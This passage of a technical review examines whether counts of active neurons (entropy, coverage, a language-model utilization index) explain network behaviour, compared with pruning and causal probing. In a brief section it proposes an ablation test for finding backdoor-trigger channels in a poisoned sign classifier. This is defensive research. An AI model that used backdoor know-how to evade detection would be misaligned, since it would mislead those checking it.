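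Amjad and colleagues compared entropy with two scores that use the class labels. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing whether the neuron fired reduces uncertainty about the class. Kullback–Leibler selectivity takes the neuron's on/off shares for each class, calculates their divergence from its shares over all pictures, and keeps the largest value. With ten equally common classes, four imaginary neurons would score as follows, in bits:

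| The neuron fires on | Entropy | Mutual information | Kullback–Leibler selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| half of the pictures in every class | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| all pictures of five classes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| all pictures of one class | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| every picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The firing of the neuron in the top row is unrelated to the class, but its entropy is as high as that of the neuron that separates the classes into two groups.

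The experiments used five fully connected designs. Three had two hidden layers and classified handwritten digits or FashionMNIST pictures of clothing, and two had four hidden layers and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers trained each design with several methods, repeating each setting 50 times for the digits and clothing and 35 times for CIFAR-10. They then removed neurons from lowest score to highest, from highest to lowest, or at random.

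Entropy was a poor guide to which neurons mattered when all the neurons in a network were ranked together. The digit network had 200 hidden neurons in two layers of 100. The researchers removed the 101 neurons with the lowest entropy, which this measure ranks as the least used. When they trained the network with a penalty on large weights, this lowered accuracy about as much as removing 101 neurons at random, with a difference of 0.19 percentage points (*p* = 0.93). When they trained it with dropout, removing the low-entropy neurons left accuracy 51.2 points lower than random removal did.

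Neurons in the first layer had lower entropy than those in the second, so the ranking removed almost the whole first layer and left the second with almost no input. The second layer had higher scores but also many redundant neurons. Amjad and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. They advise against comparing such scores across layers. Readers could easily make this comparison from NIST's diagrams, which colour every unit of ResNet101 on one scale.

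Within single layers, the measures better predicted the effect of removing neurons. In the first layer of the digit network trained with dropout, removing the 80 neurons with the lowest mutual information left accuracy 21.9 points higher than random removal did, while removing the 80 with the highest left it 47.4 points lower. In the comparable layer of a clothing network, removing the neurons with the lowest Kullback–Leibler selectivity left accuracy 15.2 points higher than random removal, and removing those with the highest left it 30.7 points lower. Entropy showed the same pattern, but weakly. Amjad and colleagues connect this weakness to entropy ignoring the class labels. All three NIST scores also ignore the labels once the pictures have been sorted into classes.

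In one layer, the first hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks trained with a weight penalty, neurons with high entropy tended to matter more, while the two label-based scores gave no useful ranking. The researchers suggest that neurons in this layer are informative mainly in combination. For example, the correct label might be "stop" exactly when one of two neurons fires but not both. If each fires on half of the signs in both classes, each has zero mutual information with the label, although the pair determines it completely. Entropy ignores the labels and gives both neurons the maximum score, so in such a layer it can identify important neurons that a label-based measure misses.

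Researchers disagree about which layers contain redundant neurons and which contain neurons that carry information jointly. Amjad and colleagues infer more redundancy in deeper layers. *Higher-Order Mutual Information Reveals Synergistic Sub-Networks for Multi-Neuron Importance*, which measures groups of neurons directly, instead reports redundancy in the first layer and joint information in the last.

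The favourable results also depended on the network's design and training. With dropout and sigmoid neurons, whose outputs vary smoothly between 0 and 1, removing 80 low-entropy neurons from the first layer of the digit network left accuracy 42.8 points lower than random removal did. With batch normalization and dropout together, none of the scores reliably predicted the damage from removing neurons. This matters for NIST's main example, ResNet101, which uses batch normalization throughout. Amjad and colleagues think that dividing outputs more finely than on and off might help in these cases. They tested no convolutional networks. A simple extension of their method would score each grid position separately, which they argue is a poor way to measure a channel's information.

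### Always off and always on

Utilization most clearly predicted a neuron's effect on the output when the neuron never fired. In the third hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the classification, while removing the other 180 had almost no effect. The second result is expected, because ablation fixes a neuron's output at zero, which changes nothing if the output was already zero.

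But a neuron that always fires also has zero entropy. In the second hidden layer of a wider CIFAR-10 network, more than half of the 750 neurons had zero entropy, yet removing them lowered the accuracy. Amjad and colleagues concluded that these neurons were always on, and that the network used the sizes of their activations. Similarly, the invented neuron F fires on all five signs, so its entropy is zero, yet it determines every label.

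Highly utilized neurons were not always important either. In the fourth layer of the narrower network, the 100 highest-ranked neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the network could still classify until the researchers removed about 250. Many of the active neurons were therefore dispensable as long as others remained.

### Evidence from pruning

Engineers have used similar measures with more success to make networks smaller. Hu, Peng and colleagues (*Network Trimming*, 2016) scored each neuron or channel by how often its output was zero across all pictures and grid positions. Unlike entropy, this score distinguishes silent neurons from those that are always on. In VGG-16, a large image classifier, 631 neurons and channels output zero more than 90 per cent of the time.

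Hu and colleagues removed units whose share of zero outputs was more than one standard deviation above their layer's average, retrained the network and repeated the process. In a small digit classifier, this cut parameters by a factor of 3.85, while accuracy fell from 99.31 to 99.26 per cent. In VGG-16, six rounds on two layers removed 122 of 512 channels and 2,583 of 4,096 neurons. Accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, rose from 68.36 to 70.44 per cent. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, which the original network did not receive.

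Accuracy before retraining is better evidence of importance, because retraining lets the remaining neurons compensate for the removed ones. The first round on the two layers of VGG-16 lowered accuracy to 64.09 per cent before retraining, a modest loss for removing 643 neurons and channels. When Hu and colleagues applied the same rule to four groups of layers at once, accuracy fell to 25.96 per cent, although the network had lost only a fifth of its parameters. Retraining brought it back to 69.55 per cent, so the final accuracy alone would have hidden how much the removed units had contributed together.

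A neuron can also be mostly inactive because what it responds to is rare. One that fires only on a single ImageNet category is inactive for 99.9 per cent of a balanced test set. Removing it could ruin accuracy on that category while lowering average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. An engineer may accept that loss, but someone trying to explain a decision about that category would have lost the most relevant neuron.

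Quétu, Liao and Tartaglione (2024), in *The Simpler The Better*, applied on/off entropy to whole layers. Their method, EASIER, averages the entropies of each layer's neurons, finds the layer with the lowest average and removes its activation function, so that values pass through unchanged. It then retrains the network and repeats the cycle until accuracy falls too far. If every neuron in a layer is always on, max(0, *x*) already has no effect, and the layer can merge with the next one into a single linear step. If a neuron is always off, removing the activation function lets its negative values through, and retraining has to compensate.

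| Network and pictures | Activation functions removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8 of 17 | 92.47% | 92.10% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 8 of 15 | 93.50% | 93.61% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 28 of 35 | 46.54% | 48.80% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 7 of 15 | 63.94% | 57.60% |
| Swin-T, Tiny ImageNet | 3 of 12 | 75.78% | 68.46% |

On/off entropy was evidently a useful guide to which layers could be simplified, though the losses in the last two rows are large. How layers were removed also mattered. *Can Unstructured Pruning Reduce the Depth in Deep Neural Networks?* (2023) introduced an earlier method that uses the same kind of entropy to decide where to cut connections. When Quétu and colleagues tried it on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the level of guessing, after one layer was removed.

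A low-entropy layer that EASIER makes linear may still contribute to the output. If its neurons are always on, the layer may pass on all the information that the network needs, but its response is already linear, so the method can remove the activation function while keeping the weights. *Layer Collapse Can be Induced by Unstructured Pruning* (2024) describes the average neuron entropy as a proxy for whether a layer can become linear and says that it is not meant to estimate the entropy of the layer's joint states.

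*Ps and Qs* (2021) applies Schaub and Hotaling's efficiency, which is based on joint states, to pruned networks that are also quantized, meaning they store their numbers with fewer bits. It states that efficiency does not directly correlate with performance.

### Why a removable neuron says little about the others

Pruning supports the claim that a neuron that is always off can be removed without changing the output. So if removing a neuron changes the output, the neuron must have been on for at least some pictures. Premise 4 depends on the converse, that a neuron affects the output if it is often on or often switches. This does not follow, because neuron D from the earlier example added states to the layer but had no influence on any label.

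A neuron may not explain a particular decision even if removing it does great damage. If the network misclassifies every kind of sign without the neuron, then the neuron is necessary for classifying signs in general, but this does not explain why the network classified a stickered stop sign as a yield sign. The bed channel comes closer to explaining decisions because removing it mainly harmed recognition of places where beds are important. Zhou and colleagues established this from what activated the channel and which classes suffered without it, not from how often it fired.

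The same approach would work on a poisoned sign classifier. An experimenter could take the 64-channel layer that NIST examined, rank its channels by how much their on/off entropy changes when the trigger is present, and remove the top ten. If the premise is right, the classifier should then label many stop signs with the trigger correctly and still label clean signs as it did before. Removing ten random channels from the same layer, or the ten with the largest weights, should do this less well. The trial should also include a clean model as a control.

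## Counts of active units in software testing and language models

Two other counts of active units have a longer experimental record than NIST's scores. Software testers count active neurons to measure how much of a network their tests have exercised, much as a programmer checks which lines of a program the tests have run. Researchers who evaluate large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, use a similar count to estimate how hard a model works. Both counts differ from utilization, but all three depend on the idea that the amount or variety of activity inside a network predicts its behavior.

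### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced neuron coverage, presents it as an estimate of how much of a network's logic a set of test inputs explores. The tester chooses a threshold *t* and calculates

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds *t* on at least one input) / (all neurons)

A neuron that fires once counts as much as one that always fires. *DeepGauge* (2018) added a finer measure, k-multisection coverage. The tester notes each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, divides this range into *k* equal sections, and calculates

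k-multisection coverage = (sections that at least one input reaches) / (*k* × all neurons)

This measure is closer to utilization than the other one, because it counts how many distinguishable outputs each neuron produces. But it treats each neuron separately, while a state records what all the neurons in a layer do together.

The invented sign classifier shows how the counts can disagree. Suppose the activations of neurons A and B both ranged from 0 to 1 on the training pictures, with *t* = 0 and *k* = 3. Each neuron's range then has three sections, ending at 0.33, 0.67 and 1, which makes six sections in total.

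| Test pictures | Different states | Neuron coverage | 3-section coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign in sunlight | 1 | 100% | 33% |
| Both clean stop signs | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Both stop signs with stickers | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Shaded stop sign and yield sign | 2 | 100% | 67% |
| All five signs | 3 | 100% | 83% |

The engineer found fewer states on the stickered signs than on the clean ones. Neuron coverage also falls, from 100 to 50 per cent, but 3-section coverage stays at 50 per cent. Neuron A is silent on the stickered signs, but neuron B reaches two sections instead of one, so the two changes cancel out. Whether the layer is "less used" on stickered signs therefore depends on which count the engineer chooses.

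Neuron coverage also reaches its maximum easily, since a single picture is enough. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that with k-multisection coverage, a single picture puts each neuron in just one section, so almost all single tests get the same score. Like utilization, this score cannot distinguish one decision from another.

Some testing criteria come even closer to counting states. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes TensorFuzz, which clusters the outputs of a whole layer and counts the clusters that the tests reach. Two outputs belong to different clusters if they are further apart than a set distance, so the method needs no cut-off at zero. Another tool, DeepCT, takes small groups of neurons within a layer and counts how many of their on/off combinations occur. If the group were the entire layer, this count would be NIST's distinct-state score.

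### Coverage and faults

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption that raising coverage makes a set of tests better. They used eight networks, of which four classified handwritten digits, two classified CIFAR-10 photographs and two steered a car from camera images. (Their printed formula counts a neuron only if it is active on every input. This must be a slip, because coverage could then never rise as a tester added inputs.)

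Each test set started as 100 pictures, spread evenly over the classes. An attack algorithm then altered the pixels so that the network would make mistakes. The researchers added a term to the attack that pushed the activations within a layer towards equal size, which made silent neurons fire and so raised coverage. They produced 2,095 test sets by varying the strength of this term, the layer it acted on and the settings of two attack algorithms. They measured fault-finding by the share of altered pictures that the network got wrong.

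There were 64 correlations between coverage and faults, one for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Of these, 33 were negative. Only two were strong and positive, at 0.76 and 0.75, and both came from the same ten-layer digit network under the same attack. A similar network with five layers gave −0.23 and −0.18 in the same conditions.

The negative results may make coverage look worse than it is. The term added to raise coverage interferes with the attack, and the average success rate fell from 65 to 35 per cent as the researchers increased the term's weight from 0 to 100,000. Part of the link between high coverage and few faults may therefore come from the way they raised coverage. However, they also found no strong positive correlation between coverage and faults in test sets made with DeepXplore and a related tool, DeepTest. They warn against treating coverage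 as the goal of testing, but do not call it useless.

At a threshold of zero, which NIST uses, the unaltered pictures already activated 86 per cent of the neurons on average, and 96 per cent in a 121-layer network, which left little to measure. Counting joint states avoids this problem, because every neuron in a layer can be active at some point even if the layer has produced only a few of its possible states. Harel-Canada and colleagues make a related point with an imaginary pair of neurons, one that detects vehicles and one that detects stop signs. A single picture containing both gives full coverage but leaves three of the four on/off combinations untested.

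They also measured coverage on 100 pictures of each digit and ranked the digits at ten thresholds. The 8 had the highest coverage, with an average rank of 2.1, and the 6 had the lowest, with 8.6. When they altered a balanced set of digits until coverage had risen by about 40 per cent, the network labelled 45 per cent of the pictures as an 8.

This partly supports premise 3, because the classes differ in how many neurons they activate and the network tended to assign the altered pictures to the class with the highest count. But the researchers changed the pixels, which affected both the count and the label, so the experiment cannot show that the count determines the label. They also did not compare the ranking with one from an untrained network or with the amount of ink in each digit. Either comparison could show that the differences come from the pictures.

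Earlier studies had reported that tests with high coverage find many faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes this mainly to the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors. These occur throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide into small regions, so a search for them can find faults whatever the coverage. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that using coverage to decide which tests to run first was neither effective nor efficient.

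### Errors and harmless changes in text

NIST's filter experiment lacked a control in which the input changed but the label did not. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) included one in *Antidote or Placebo?*, a study of coverage in language models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and changed letters or words to make two copies of each, one that the model still classified correctly and one that it misclassified. If coverage responds to errors, adding the misclassified copies to the original texts should raise it much more than adding the correctly classified ones.

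The difference was very small. In models of Llama-2's type, 100-section coverage rose by 3.8 percentage points with the harmless copies and 4.2 with the error-causing ones. In models of BERT's type, the increases were 2.8 and 2.9 points. The average difference over all the criteria is 0.32 per cent in the abstract, and the text also gives 0.28, but the published table works out at about 0.23 percentage points. Many of the individual differences were statistically significant, so the measures are somewhat related to errors, but most of the increase came from adding new texts.

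Coverage tracked the variety of the texts much better. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts of one class, 5,000 texts of the same class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 comparisons. This fits the simpler explanation that varied inputs produce varied activity, which would also account for the shifts NIST saw in signs with varied colours.

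Coverage was more useful for guiding a search. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals. Random changes alone caused 1,589 errors. Also keeping the texts that raised neuron coverage and altering them further caused 1,604, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Two other criteria, based on whether a neuron's activation goes beyond its range on the training data, led to 1,815 and 1,801 errors. Using all three criteria together led to 2,045. The useful signal therefore came mainly from unusual activations, and the number of active neurons added little.

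Testers have also tried to measure a layer's joint activity without counting active units. Neural coverage (NLC) adds up how much the activations in a layer vary and how much they vary together. NLC often fell when Ren and colleagues added altered texts to the test set, because texts similar to those already in the set reduce the overall variation. A 2026 review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, objects that a coverage measure should not fall as the test set grows or depend on the order of the tests. The first objection also applies to normalized entropy.

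### The Model Utilization Index

Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Model Utility Law*, use the word "utilization" for a different quantity. Their Model Utilization Index (MUI) supplements benchmark scores. If two language models do equally well on a test, the researchers consider the one that used less of its network more capable. This idea is close to the neural efficiency hypothesis that inspired Schaub and Hotaling, but the calculation is different.

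It begins by deciding which neurons matter. As the model answers a test question, Cao and colleagues give each neuron in its feed-forward layers a contribution score, which estimates how much the neuron promoted the tokens that the model produced. In each layer, they select the neurons with the highest scores, up to a thousandth of the layer. They then combine the selections for all questions in the test:

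MUI = (neurons selected for at least one question) / (all neurons)

A second version uses features from sparse autoencoders, which convert a layer's activations into a larger set of features that are mostly inactive. It selects the 50 most active features in each layer.

In a hypothetical layer of 1,000 neurons, each answer selects one neuron. If five answers select neurons 17, 17, 402, 17 and 88, the MUI is 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. If all five select neuron 17, it is 0.1 per cent. Every answer has the same selection limit, so the index can hardly show that one answer took more effort than another. It mainly measures how much answers to different questions rely on the same neurons.

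Cao and colleagues calculated the index for general-purpose models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They combined six benchmarks: GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, ARC-Challenge for science, HumanEval and MBPP for programming, and BIG-bench Hard for general reasoning. Better models had a lower index, and the researchers fitted the curve

MUI = 26.049 − 3.534 × ln *P*

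where *P* is the benchmark score and both quantities are percentages. The curve gives an index of 12.2 per cent for a score of 50 and 9.8 per cent for a perfect score. Each doubling of the score lowers the index by about 2.4 points. The researchers call this relation the "Utility Law" and suggest that 9.77 per cent may be the lowest utilization one can expect, though they caution that the figure may not be precise.

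A curve based on a few related models is limited evidence for a "law". The newer models tend to score higher, but they differ from the older ones in much besides the index. The relation also looks different within a single model. Cao and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published copies from various stages of training. The index broadly rose along with performance for roughly the first 3 trillion tokens of training text. It fell consistently only between 3 and 4 trillion tokens, while performance improved.

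Specialized models, which the researchers left out of the fit, also depart from the curve. On the programming test, CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 trained further on program code, had a higher score and a higher index than Llama 2. Cao and colleagues name four directions in which a model can move, one for each combination of rising or falling performance and index. These names may help a developer describe what happened in training, but a rise in the index alone does not show whether the model improved.

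The researchers also tested whether the index helps to rank models. They divided each benchmark score by the square root of the index and compared the resulting order of nine models with a reference order. The average rank correlation was 0.894, against 0.864 for the benchmark scores alone. But they had made the reference order by hand, guided by their plot of performance against the index, so the comparison is partly circular.

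There is better evidence that the contribution score finds neurons that affect the output. When Cao and colleagues masked the neurons it selected in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model's performance fell much more steeply than when they masked the same number at random, which is a suitable comparison for an ablation test. Masking neurons selected on the mathematics questions of GSM8K sharply lowered the GSM8K score and affected the ARC-Challenge score more gradually.

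It doesn't test the index. The index records only how many neurons were selected, not which ones, just as utilization scores discard which states occurred. Any faithfulness the index has comes from the method that selected the neurons, and the index would still produce a percentage if that method picked irrelevant ones.

The index also did not differ significantly between equal-sized sets of correct and incorrect answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign of reliability, because the measure does not depend on whether the model was right. That is reasonable for their purpose of evaluating models and sets of test questions. They do not offer the index as an explanation of single answers, and this result suggests that it would explain them poorly.

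As with coverage, the index increased with the variety of the inputs. About 600 questions covering mathematics, programming and general abilities gave a similar index to 1,200 questions covering only one of these.

### Counting states in a transformer

Ren's group and Cao's group both studied transformers, the design behind most large language models, but neither scored the joint states of a layer. Applying NIST's procedure to a transformer would require several changes, starting with the threshold.

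Zero is a natural threshold after ResNet101's rectifying steps, but many transformers have no such steps. BERT and GPT-2 use a smoother function called GELU, which multiplies its input *x* by the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. An input of −0.75 gives −0.17, so a neuron with the mark 0 may still pass on a sizeable negative number. Inputs of −3 and 0.01 give −0.004 and 0.005, which are almost the same but get different marks.

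Each feed-forward neuron in a Llama model multiplies two numbers, and the product is positive when both are positive or both are negative. The mark 1 can therefore stand for either case. The original T5 does not have this ambiguity, because its feed-forward layers use max(0, *x*).

The marks would also give less information about a transformer's calculation. In the invented sign classifier, a state determines which simple formula leads to the output. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different tokens in proportions that change smoothly with the text, so even a complete record of on/off marks would not determine the formula.

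The tester must also decide what counts as one recording. Token positions could replace grid positions, with one state per token. Ren and colleagues instead averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text, which gives each neuron one value per text. Computing a state from these averages can produce one that occurred on none of the tokens. Suppose a text has two tokens, and two neurons have activations of 0.4 and −0.2 on the first token and −0.2 and 0.4 on the second. The tokens' states are 10 and 01, but both neurons average 0.1, so the state of the text would be 11.

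Keeping the tokens separate causes other difficulties. Image classifiers usually take inputs of a fixed size, but texts differ in length, so a class of longer texts would produce more recordings and have a higher maximum entropy. In models such as GPT-2 and Llama, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so if all the test prompts begin with the same 50-token instruction, the first 50 positions produce the same states every time. This lowers the entropy whatever the rest of the prompt contains. A model that writes free text also has no short list of classes, so the tester would have to decide which outputs belong together before computing a class encoding.

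Layer width is the most serious obstacle. With 2,500 texts of 128 tokens each, a tester gets 320,000 recordings, which limits the entropy to 18.3 bits. The feed-forward layers of the standard BERT have 3,072 neurons, so their normalized entropy could not exceed 0.6 per cent. Those of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 have 11,008 neurons, which lowers the limit to 0.17 per cent. The limit for NIST's 64-channel layer was 35.8 per cent. The tester would need 2¹¹⁰ recordings, or about 10³³ tokens, for even a score of 1 per cent to be possible in the Llama-2 layer. At any realistic sample size, the score would mostly reflect the number of tokens and how often states repeat.

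A tester could count the on/off combinations of small groups of neurons, as DeepCT does. A Llama-2 layer of 11,008 neurons contains about 61 million pairs with four combinations each, which a large computer could record. But it also contains about 222 billion groups of three, with eight combinations each. Ren and colleagues left such criteria out of their experiments because the computation required grows exponentially with group size.

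## Comparison with probing

Probing starts from the same recordings as a utilization score but uses them to train a second, much smaller model. This model, the probe, predicts a chosen property of the input from one layer's activations. In the NIST papers, a "probe" is instead a measuring point and involves no training. *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns* relates its scores to concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activation space that correspond to meaningful concepts. A linear probe finds a direction of this kind, which a utilization score does not contain.

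### Training and testing a linear probe

The researcher runs labelled inputs through the trained network, leaves its weights alone, and saves the activations of one layer. The labels can describe anything about the input, such as the type of sign or the brightness of the sky. A program then chooses one weight *w* for each of the layer's *N* neurons and a constant *b*, so that

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*_N*a*_N + *b*

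is positive for inputs with the property and negative for the rest, where *a*₁ to *a*_N are the activations. Finally, the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on inputs that the program did not use for fitting.

A probe uses the size of every activation and a label for every input. A utilization score keeps only the on/off marks and then discards which marks occurred. However, it needs no labels beyond the pictures' classes, and nobody has to guess in advance which property matters. The probe needs far less data. For the 64-channel ResNet101 layer, with each channel averaged over its grid, a few thousand pictures are plenty to fit a linear probe's 65 numbers. Those pictures would cover only a tiny fraction of the layer's 2⁶⁴ possible on/off states.

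Suppose a layer has two neurons, G and H, and a researcher fits a probe to the first four signs below and tests it on the last two:

| Sign | G | H | State | G − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 0.4 |
| Stop sign 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Yield sign 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 11 | −0.2 |
| Yield sign 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| New stop sign | 0.7 | 0.3 | 11 | 0.4 |
| New yield sign | 0.5 | 0.4 | 11 | 0.1 |

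In the first four rows, each class produces the states 11 and 10 once, so all three utilization scores are the same for both classes. Even a complete list of the states would not distinguish the classes. But the probe G − H − 0.2 is positive for every stop sign and negative for every yield sign, including the two new signs. Neither neuron could separate the classes alone, because the probe depends on the difference between their activations.

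### Did the probe read the property or learn it?

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task from almost any representation that identifies its inputs, so high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the layer. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech (45 categories) from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random category that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing each word's category.

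| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest one is nearly as accurate on meaningless labels. Even the linear probe memorizes a good deal. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to identify.

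*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that accuracy on random labels must come from the probe alone. It tested a method that reached 74.48 per cent on random categories, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The objection has some force, because a layer that identifies each word clearly makes any word-by-word labelling easier to learn.

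Researchers still use the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines selectivity in the same way. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether activations copied from a language model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing the position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The paper measures probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with an average AUC difference of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

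### Readable but unused

The more serious objection to probing is that a layer can contain information the rest of the network ignores. Selectivity does not address this objection. If the weights leading out of G and H were zero, the probe would still classify every sign correctly. Utilization has the same weakness, as the example of the idle neuron D showed.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a network uses the information a probe reads by removing that information. They fitted a linear probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. In the two-neuron layer, removing the direction G − H replaces both activations with their average. Stop sign 1 and yield sign 1 both become (0.7, 0.7), so no probe can separate them.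 The other two signs become (0.15, 0.15) and (0.05, 0.05), which a second probe can still tell apart. Removing the second probe's direction as well sets both activations to zero for every sign. The researchers then passed the altered activations to the rest of the network and measured how much its predictions worsened. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which predicted words with 94 per cent accuracy before any removal:

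| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

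Probes identified phrase boundaries from BERT's representations much more accurately than guessing, which would have been right about 59 per cent of the time, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between how accurately probes could identify a property and how important it was to BERT's predictions (the coefficient was 0.085 in size, printed in the paper as 8.5). But with only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result.

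Even phrase boundaries were useful in some settings. In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2 per cent. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random removal. A finding that a property is "unused" therefore applies only to a particular layer and task.

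The size of the other effects depends heavily on the removal method. To erase grammatical roles, the researchers removed 738 directions from activations of 768 numbers, which removes most other information too. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six tests. With the original method, word accuracy fell to 8.7 per cent after removing grammatical roles, but to 4.7 per cent after removing random directions. The same happened with fine part-of-speech categories, so in these two cases the drop in accuracy was not evidence that BERT used the property.

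Two newer methods need to remove only one direction per category, or 41 for grammatical roles. Mean projection takes these directions from the average activations of each category, and LEACE provably removes all linearly readable information about the property. Word accuracy was 79.5 per cent after mean projection and 86.8 per cent after LEACE, compared with about 94 per cent after random removal. BERT seems to use grammatical roles, but removing them lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of 87. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the test on phrase boundaries because the original data were unavailable.

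### Pairing probes with interventions

Recent work answers the objection by changing the activations along a probe's direction to test whether the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate but pick out different directions, so accuracy alone cannot show which direction, if any, the model uses.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed how a very accurate probe can pick the wrong one. They studied probes that predict a number and fitted them with and without a penalty on large weights. If one rewrites the activations in terms of directions that are uncorrelated with one another, the weight on each direction is

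*w* = *c* / (*v* + λ/*n*)

where *c* is the direction's covariance with the target, *v* is its variance, λ is the strength of the penalty and *n* is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has *c* = 0.5 and *v* = 1, and another hardly varies and has a tiny, accidental link to the target, with *c* = 0.001 and *v* = 0.0001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the accidental direction dominates. With λ/*n* = 0.1, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01.

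They tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. They took the activations for one person's name, say someone born in the 1920s, and replaced the component along the probe's direction with the value from someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade of birth should move towards the second person's. For comparison, they also trained a direction on the results of such interventions, without regard to how well birth years could be read from it.

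| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Both columns are mean squared errors, the first on a standardized scale and the second in decades. Not intervening at all also gives an intervention error of 13.7, so the direction that read the year best had no useful effect on the prediction. Testing this probe on new people revealed the problem, because its reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unpenalized probe read even new data about ten times better than the penalized one, and intervening with it still had almost no effect.

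Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty based on the result of the intervention. The advice is based on one language model and one small transformer, and it covers only probes that predict numbers, whereas most probes sort inputs into classes. Their best direction also moved the predictions only part of the way.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies a probe that separates true from false statements. The paper breaks the probe's direction into sparse-autoencoder features and removes selected features from the model. When features were chosen partly by how active they were, removing them changed the model's behaviour in 17.6 per cent of cases, nearly three times as often as removing the features best aligned with the probe.

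A probe can also miss information that a network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count black shapes. The network has separate activations for each patch of the picture and for a summary position from which it takes its answer. They copied the activations of a shape's patch from a picture with two shapes into the matching patch of a picture with one. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though a probe was poor at reading the count from such patches. In the last layers, the probe's accuracy was above 90 per cent, but copying no longer had an effect. Huang and Chang confirmed the general pattern on 20 pairs of pictures, using a single trained network.

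Unlike a utilization score, a probe identifies activations that an experimenter can alter, though this does not by itself make the probe faithful.

### A control task for utilization

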